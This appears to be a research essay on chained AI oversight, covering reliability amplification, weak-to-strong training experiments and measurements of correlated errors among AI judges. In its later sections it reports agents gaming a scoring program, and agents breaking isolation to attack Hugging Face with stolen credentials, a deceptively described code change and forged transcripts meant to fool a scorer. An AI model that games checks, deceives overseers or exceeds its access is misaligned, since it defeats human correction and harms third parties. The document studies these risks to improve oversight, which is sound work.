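A pass without any retraining is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier example of 100 systems, ten were dishonest, and the overseer flagged half of these along with 20% of the honest ones. Five of the 77 systems that passed were dishonest, so passing reduced the chance that a system was dishonest from 10% to 6.5%. Those five are likely the best at hiding, so a second inspection of the same kind would catch fewer than half of them.

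Promotion then gives the system a role that its inspection did not cover. Dung and Mai count bad generalisation from alignment training as a weakness of six of their seven methods, more than any other condition on their list. If the cause lies in how developers train all their models, honesty could fail to carry over to the new role at every promotion.

Trustworthiness may not last, either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which alignment needs continual maintenance. The pressure on alignment grows as AI systems do more than people have the resources to check, and beyond a certain level of pressure, a fixed amount of human oversight can no longer keep alignment from decaying. The paper calls using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut that "manufactures false confidence, as correlated blind spots propagate". This is a theoretical prediction,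 and its strength depends on how much models' errors coincide. But if trustworthiness does decay, developers could not rely on an inspection that B passed a year ago and would have to repeat the earlier steps from time to time.

### Reliability amplification

If errors build up along a chain, developers need a way to remove them between steps. In October 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a method for this called reliability amplification. It aims to combine several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a team that does so more often.

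In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the team picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each agent independently has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being hostile. The chance that two or more are hostile is only about $3\varepsilon^2$. The chance that exactly one is hostile is about $3\varepsilon$, so the result depends on how often a single hostile agent gets its way. If that probability is $h$, the team fails with probability

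$$3\varepsilon h + 3\varepsilon^2$$

approximately. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the honest agents cannot tell good proposals from bad, $h$ is one third, and the team fails about 1% of the time, so voting achieves nothing. If they let the hostile agent win only one time in ten, the team fails 0.3% of the time. If they never let it win, the team fails 0.03% of the time.

In ordinary redundant computing, a computer runs the same calculation three times and takes the majority answer. All the correct runs agree, but honest agents may give different good answers. Suppose an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with good answers cannot come to agree with each other, no vote can reliably single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

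A plan with many stages is harder still. The team might adopt one agent's first move, which makes sense only as part of that agent's larger plan. If that agent later fails, the others do not know how to continue. To avoid this, the agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry on, and discussing it would leave less time for the work.

The method also needs agents of similar ability. A hostile agent that is much more capable than the others could propose actions whose dangers they cannot see, or tip the vote between two honest proposals towards the riskier one. In an oversight chain, a team of overseers could therefore check one another's work, but the system they oversee could not safely join the discussion as an equal.

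The most doubtful condition is that agents turn hostile at random. If some questions make an agent fail 80% of the time, a majority vote among three fails 90% of the time on those questions. The method therefore needs a separate defence against inputs that reliably cause failures. If training has given a model a hidden aim, every copy has it, so three copies would be hostile together with probability $\varepsilon$ and the vote would offer no protection. Separately trained models would help only if their training did not tend to produce the same aim.

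Even when it works, the method costs some capability, because the agents spend part of their effort checking each other. Suppose that each step up in capability gains $\Delta'$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while each round of reliability amplification loses $\Delta$ in capability and divides the failure rate by $R$. The overall process makes progress only if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

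This means that the capability gained by giving up some reliability must exceed the capability lost in restoring that reliability. For example, suppose each step up adds 10 units of capability and doubles the failure rate, while each round of checking removes 12 units and cuts the failure rate to an eighth. After three steps up and one round of checking, the system is 18 units more capable and as reliable as before.

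The starting failure rate can also matter. Suppose each step up multiplies the failure rate by ten, and voting then works perfectly. A failure rate that starts at 1% rises to 10% and falls back only to about 3%, so it grows with every cycle. If it starts at 0.1%, it rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the system improves. The starting rate must be below about 0.33% for the system to improve. By this calculation, how well the first overseer in a chain is vetted may determine whether errors grow or shrink afterwards.

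Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that the method would make enough progress. He believed that if it does not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weaker ones. He also noted that training might dampen errors without any voting. If an overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and fails 1% of the time, its failures change an action's average score by at most 0.01, so a system trained to maximise the score should still avoid actions that deserve very low scores. This protection disappears if the system can predict when the overseer will fail.

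### Chains that never end

The theory of tiling agents is about AI systems that build successors, which then build their own, with each generation keeping the previous one's goals. Such a sequence could go on indefinitely. If it does, even a tiny fixed risk of failure in each generation makes eventual failure certain, as with the control half-life.

An endless chain can have a chance of lasting only if the conditional failure rates shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the failure rates are $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14$ and so on, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to zero. If they are $\tfrac14, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{16}$ and so on, the chance of survival never falls below 50%.

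The rates can shrink because each generation is better at checking its successor, or because the failures depend on each other. Suppose the only risk is a mistake in the original design, which has a 10% chance of existing and would appear in the first step. A chain that gets through the first step is then safe forever. Tiling research has therefore concentrated on mathematical proof. If each agent uses the same assumptions to prove its successor safe, all generations share the risk that those assumptions are wrong, instead of each adding an independent risk. Wrong assumptions would make all the proofs worthless at once.

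A looser approach would be to give each generation a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means an unrecoverable catastrophe. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected score of the next generation is at least as high as the current score. Because the score never exceeds 1, the chance that it is above zero at any given later time is at least its expected value, which is at least the starting score. A chain that began at 0.9 would therefore have at least a 90% chance of lasting forever. Individual generations could get worse, as long as possible gains made up for possible losses on average.

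Nobody knows how to build such a score, so this mostly restates the goal. It is also unclear what evidence could show that the condition holds. Tests of one generation support conclusions about situations similar to those tested, but each new generation is more capable and may face situations that no earlier one did.

The chain formula gives a similar result. If the overseers' slope is steeper than the overseen systems' slope, the odds against the overseer shrink by a constant factor at each step, so the failure rates have a finite sum. In the earlier example with an overseers' slope of 1.5, an initial advantage of 200 points and a gap of 1,000, six steps succeeded 19% of the time. If that chain continued forever with steps of the same size, it would still succeed 17% of the time, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few steps. But this requires the overseers' ratings to rise without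 limit, which the double ReLU curve rules out. Once overseers stop improving, the failure rates stop shrinking, and a long enough chain will fail.

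## Chains that have been run: training experiments and present practice

Engels and colleagues calculated how well chains of overseers would perform but never ran one. Weak-to-strong training is the closest anyone has come to running one. In this method, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels and can then label data for an even stronger model.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this method at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The team trained a small model, which took the place of the human supervisor, on correct answers to some task. The small model then answered new questions, and its answers, including the wrong ones, became the training data for a much larger model, the student.

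The student could learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. The hope is that it already has most of the relevant knowledge from its original training on text, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. In that case it can end up better than its supervisor.

To measure how far this happens, the team trains another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is then

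$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct answers.

A student can have a positive PGR and still perform worse than the same large model did before any weak supervision. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that the student should be compared with that earlier model. If the large model in this example already scored 75%, the weak labels made it worse, even though the PGR is 0.5.

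Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. In a single step, the results depended heavily on the task:

- On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the gap was small, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.
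- In predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

The last task is the closest to oversight, because developers use models of people's preferences to grade other models during training.

### Chess puzzles in three steps

Since small gaps worked better than large ones in chess, Burns and colleagues tried splitting the large gaps into three steps, with two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student. Each student learned from its predecessor's labels to predict the best move, then labelled puzzles for its successor.

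In chess, the chains beat a single large step, especially for larger final students. With one step, accuracy levelled off as the student got further ahead of its supervisor, but with a chain it kept rising. In preliminary tests on the other tasks, chains helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in predicting preferences. The team's explanation is that chess was the only task where the share of the performance gap recovered shrank as the student got further ahead of its supervisor, so only chess had much to gain from shorter steps.

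Simple arithmetic suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose a supervisor is right 20% of the time, and three successive students have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If every step recovers half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling, training the strongest student directly from the supervisor reaches 50%, while a chain through all three students reaches 30%, then 45%, then 62.5%. The chain does better even though short steps recover no larger a share of the gap than long ones, because each student has a better teacher than the one before. It does worse only if each short step recovers less than about 31% of the gap while direct training still recovers half.

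The small gains on the language benchmarks therefore suggest that the later steps recovered less than would be expected from the single-step results. This may be because students copy more errors from teachers close to their own level. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with a weak supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. A chain keeps each student close to its teacher's level, so it may lose some of the protection against copied errors that a larger gap provides.

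Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's wrong labels.

Even so, errors in a training chain can shrink from one step to the next, because a student can correct its teacher. The chain formula doesn't include this kind of recovery. Leike and colleagues hoped for such damping in 2018, and the chess results are evidence that it can happen, at least over three steps.

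### Two tests with one intermediate model

Two studies in 2024 tried chains of two steps. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student model makes its mistakes where its supervisor cannot detect them. They trained one copy of a strong model on a weak model's labels for harmlessness, and another copy on those labels with a competing goal added, such as being helpful. The competing goal made the second copy get some cases wrong that the first got right.

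The "deception score" is the share of these new errors that occur in cases where the strong model knows the right answer and the weak model does not. The team counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer at least 75% confidence. If the competing goal causes 100 new errors and 40 of them occur in such cases, the score is 0.4. The team's first experiments produced scores of around 0.2 or higher, with some above 0.5. The scores rose as the gap between the two models grew.

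The name suggests intent, which the score doesn't measure. A stronger model also has more knowledge that its supervisor lacks, so more of its errors would fall in this area by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this for one weak model and found that the score grew faster than the area did. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the result doesn't show that the strong model was trying to hide anything.

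Yang and colleagues then placed an intermediate model between various weak models and Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The deception score was consistently lower than with direct supervision, and accuracy was higher. They suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covered some of the cases that the weak model missed. But the improvement was limited, and with only two steps, the experiment can't show whether adding more would help further. The score is a proportion, so it could fall either because the student made fewer hidden errors or because it made more visible ones.

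Somerstep and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They had weak models teach stronger ones to talk like a pirate, a skill unrelated to factual accuracy, so they could measure separately how much of the style and how many of the weak models' errors the stronger models picked up. One weak model, Falcon 7B, answered in pirate style that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, when the actor was actually Paul Newman.

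Their chain ran from a weak model to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o graded the final model's answers from 1 to 10, separately for content and style. On TruthfulQA questions, style scores were about 8 with three of the four weak models. Content scores were between 2.9 and 5.3, depending on the weak model. The team concluded that the intermediate model partly protected accuracy but still let through too many errors.

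A different method kept content scores between 7.1 and 7.6. It shows the strong model a few of the weak model's answers as examples, has it answer the remaining questions, and trains it on those answers. The strong model picks up the style from the examples and supplies the facts itself. Burns and colleagues had similar success in a single step by rewarding students for confidence in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

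Both methods rely more on the student's own judgement, which is sensible if the student merely knows more than its teacher. In an oversight chain, however, the student is the system that developers don't yet trust, and these methods would let it produce its own training signal or overrule its teacher's.

### A longer chain with filtered labels

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) ran a longer chain, again on chess puzzles, from a 0.6-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 to a 14-billion-parameter one. The chain seems to have had at least four steps. The 4-billion model scored differently in the chain than when the smallest model taught it directly, so another model must have come between them, presumably the 1.7-billion version.

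The team wanted to teach each student only from labels that were probably right. A small additional network, the trust function, used the teacher's internal activations at the end of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The team trained this network on puzzles with known solutions, then applied it to new puzzles and kept only the answers with the highest estimates as labels.

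This works well in chess. The smallest model solved only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter matched the recorded solution. The next table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each student solved.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, directly from the smallest model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered labels, chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
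| Filtered labels, directly from the smallest model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered labels, chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | **48.2** |
| Recorded solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With filtering, the chain's lead over direct teaching grew from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. Without filtering, the chain still led, by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model but by only 0.5 and 1.0 for the larger ones. Errors in the unfiltered labels probably cancelled most of the benefit of a better teacher.

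Part of the filtered chain's advantage came from having a larger teacher at the last step. When the 8-billion model taught the 14-billion model without the earlier steps, the student solved 46.1% of puzzles. That accounts for about half of the chain's 4.1-point lead. The other half apparently came from the training the 8-billion model had received in the chain.

Surprisingly, the final student beat a model trained on the same number of recorded solutions. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles in direct teaching but replaced the teacher's moves with the recorded ones, the largest student still solved 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but a random selection with the same mix of difficulty did not help the larger students. Also, some of the teacher's supposed errors were good moves. The chess engine Stockfish often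 rated them above the recorded solution.

Two features of the filter make this chain easier than an oversight chain. The filter needs correct answers to learn from, and its trust function depends on the particular teacher's activations, so each new teacher needs a new one. People in effect check a sample of every teacher's work against known solutions, which they could do only for A in the chain of A, B, C and D. The team found that a trust function could transfer to different questions of the same type, such as from easier mathematics problems to harder ones. It worked less well when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

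The filter can also discard low-confidence labels. In one test, the team set a threshold meant to keep wrong labels below 10%, and only 16% of the labels passed. A teacher can discard the other 84% because the student can learn chess from the rest, but an overseer has to judge all of a system's work, including the cases where its confidence is lowest.

### What training chains leave untested

The students in these experiments learned from the labels they were given and were not trying to defeat their teachers. The overseen systems in Engels and colleagues' games did play the role of an adversary. None of the experiments in this section combined an adversary with a sequence of steps, so the conditional success rates of an oversight chain remain unmeasured.

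Accuracy is also a poor substitute for trustworthiness, since a dishonest student could solve chess puzzles just as well as an honest one. Filtering the labels may not make the student more honest either. Yang and colleagues trained the strong model only on labels that were both correct and confident, which is what a perfect trust function would provide, and the deception score did not improve.

The training chains also had no inspection step. Every student became the next teacher regardless of how well it had learned, whereas an oversight chain should stop when a system fails inspection. The experiments are therefore a fair test of how errors carry over, but they don't test whether an overseer would notice them.

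Burns and colleagues name two further differences between their experiments and the real problem. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so they may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than current students imitate a small model's. Current students have also read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, whereas a superhuman system would have few examples of superhuman work, so its knowledge might be harder to bring out with weak labels.

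Most of these chains had two or three steps. In Engels and colleagues' model, an easy game over a large gap requires more steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether errors would build up over chains of that length. Only the Trust Functions chain had more than three steps, and it had fresh correct answers to rely on.

### AI checking AI in 2026

Laboratories already use AI to check AI, but mostly not as part of a chain of overseers. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. At the third stage, automatic reviews check much of the work, and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny says Anthropic is at this stage and moving towards the fourth, where hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development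 in August 2026. Under its definition, people still supervise and approve the work Claude leads but do not have to understand it.

In Anthropic's most detailed public example, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of improving weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

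This was a single step of weak-to-strong training. Not all of the best methods worked in other settings; one worked on both mathematics and code, while another failed on code. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also had a second kind of oversight, a scoring program that checked the agents. It held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each submission. The agents found several ways to cheat it. Some changed their answer to one question at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next generation. When the task was to judge code, agents ran the code instead of using the weak teacher.

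Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Unlimited submissions made the problem worse. A limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours would stop the tricks, but under any practical limit the agents used their attempts more carefully. The chain formula, by contrast, gives each system one attempt per step.

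People caught the cheating by examining the agents' work, and tested the results on separate data. They could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking an idea took far less time than coming up with one. The team expects this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Anthropic has since extended the approach by having Claude train other models to do better on public tests of deception, flattery and resistance to misuse. Someone also has to check that a better score on these tests reflects better behaviour.

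An investigation in the summer of 2026 put AI overseers under more pressure. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in which its agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to fool the program that would score their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what had happened.

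The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This was too much for people to read in time, so agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often by managing layers of other agents. The researchers checked samples by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and much of it was hard to interpret.

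The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the incident, its conclusion was even further from the truth, because it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

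Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, described the analysis agents that served as overseers in this investigation as "similarly capable" to the agents they were investigating. These overseers were not weaker, vetted systems, and about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased OpenAI model ran nearly all the rest. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying but was not confident that it would have detected one.

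The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this technique. An automated search for such tampering missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board. In Engels and colleagues' games, by contrast, the overseer can rely on the transcript.

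METR judged that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors in the investigation, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been impossible in the time available. The researchers could still establish some facts independently. For example, they confirmed their estimates of when events happened by comparing 20 of them with exact times from OpenAI. A commentary in Semafor treated the investigation as a real-world test of whether friendly AI can counter rogue AI and concluded that it "came up short", which is too harsh a verdict on the method.

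Oversight in practice therefore differs from the chain model, in some ways that raise the estimated chance of success and others that lower it. People take part at many points and can catch an error before it spreads, as they did with Claude's cheating. But systems get many attempts, and the AI overseer may be no more trustworthy than the system it checks. Adding layers of agents that all run the same model also doesn't narrow a capability gap.

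Laboratories could measure some of these effects directly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a laboratory tells an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual checks catch it. The test would measure success rates for single steps under working conditions, including people, retries and real tools. A laboratory that repeated it after each promotion could begin to estimate conditional success rates. But the results would cover only the kinds of sabotage the system attempted on request, and Wen and colleagues' agents cheated in ways nobody had thought to request.

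## Measurements of errors that models share

The gap between a chain's true success rate and the product of its steps' success rates depends on how often models fail on the same cases. Researchers have measured this overlap mainly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

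Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Even independent models could agree more often than they would by choosing at random, though, because question writers include wrong answers that look right.

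Comparing pairs of models with each other avoids much of this problem, because every pair answered the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Accuracy also predicted agreement, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. Models from the same developer agreed only 2.2 points more often on Helm.

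Some of the pairs of models with the most similar errors had no known connection. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. A developer who chose these two as independent overseers would have gained almost nothing from the second.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes into account how confident each model is. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Their similarity is

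$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they instead agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, overseers will share more of their blind spots at the later steps of a chain, where people are least able to check them.

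### The effective number of votes

The studies of AI judges bear on steps where several overseers inspect the same work. They summarise the overlap as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the real panel's. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

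Suppose four judges form two pairs. The members of each pair always make the same errors, and the two pairs err independently. Of the six possible pairings, two have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0, so the average is one third. The formula gives $4/(1 + 3 \times \tfrac13) = 2$, which is correct because each pair is equivalent to one judge.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. In the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to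 only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

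A panel with more effective votes is not necessarily better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking each judge to pick the better chatbot response in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
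| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different developers, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They still formed the most accurate panel because each made few errors. For a developer, the low number of effective votes mainly means that adding the second and third judges improved accuracy little, because the majority vote was only about a percentage point more accurate than the average member.

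Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all flaws, and every two of them miss a quarter together, as they would if their errors were independent. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to a quarter. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, so the size of the gap between the two figures is uncertain.

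### Judges that work differently

If similar models make similar mistakes, developers might do better with overseers of a different kind. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They compared these with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgements about essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated.

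Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 errors that each decision model had made with especially high confidence. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answers in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 50% and 48%. Replacing the three language models with higher-priced models from the same developers hardly changed the figure for Jev.

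Some of these errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, 62 were on texts where the raters had disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. The overlap is still a problem for anyone who uses a cheap judge first and sends only its uncertain cases to a better one. The best such arrangement with these language models was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the threshold for sending cases on chosen in hindsight.

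Another option is to read a model's internal activations instead of its answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared the two approaches using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets as true or false, and linear probes were trained to judge the same claims from the models' activations.

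Gorbett and colleagues measured "false agreement", the share of false claims that both members of a pair accept. It is the sum of the overlap expected by chance and the overlap due to correlation. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found false agreement of 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from the chance overlap, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were at least as correlated. Giving overseers access to activations may therefore make each step safer without making a second overseer much more useful.

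Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between these probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The false agreement rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

Such a test normally requires known answers, which are scarce at the later steps of a chain, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute. They asked the models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the answers the two models agreed on were false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11%. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim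 and reject the true one, and a deceptive system would have strong reason to be consistent in this way.

### How much of the correlation comes from hard questions

Models could fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. After they adjusted for the estimated difficulty of each question, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative.

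However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because of the same gap in training, the question looks hard and the results don't show the shared gap. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation. As they added models from other developers, correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors, and concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

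Controlling for difficulty removes less of the correlation when the measure of difficulty comes from outside the panel. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps only the correlation due to difficulty, the average fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the errors of small open models. After they controlled for it, the correlation among the leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. These checks could still miss questions that are easy for people, or for small models, but hard for every leading model.

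The reason two overseers miss the same flaw affects the remedy more than the risk. Both have missed it, whether the flaw is hard to see or their training shares a gap. But replacing one of them with an equally capable model from another developer can help only if the cause is the shared gap.

### An overseer and the system it checks

Correlated errors can also make a step with a single overseer less likely to succeed. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B.

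Kim and colleagues examined what happens if a judge treats its own answers as the answer key. Such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them, and underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own are wrong. In an oversight chain, the system is more capable than its overseer, so an overseer that judged this way would miss shared errors and raise many false alarms.

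A larger capability gap may make errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07, compared with about 0.42 between leading models from different developers. But the small models had an average error rate of 34%, compared with 11% for the leading models. At those rates, a small model would be wrong in about 43% of the cases where a given leading model was wrong, and a second leading model would be wrong in about 48%. The small model's greater independence therefore barely makes up for its lower accuracy.

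The chain formula assumes that reducing the gap between overseer and system helps the overseer in a simple, predictable way. If a smaller gap also makes their errors more alike, short steps would help less than the formula predicts, and the best chain might have fewer steps. The result covers only two groups of models, which is not enough to show how error correlation changes over the gaps in between.

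Training shows a similar pattern. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students improved more from weak-to-strong training when they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students closer to their supervisor's level copied more of its mistakes.

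None of these measurements comes from an overseer inspecting a system that is trying to deceive it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI both writes and tests, describes how developers could measure dependence between a builder and its checker by comparing how often the checker misses flaws in the builder's own work with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws but 30% of the builder's own, the two fail together three times as often as they would if they were independent. The framework recommends a separate figure for each type of flaw, since a checker could be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on file-access rules.

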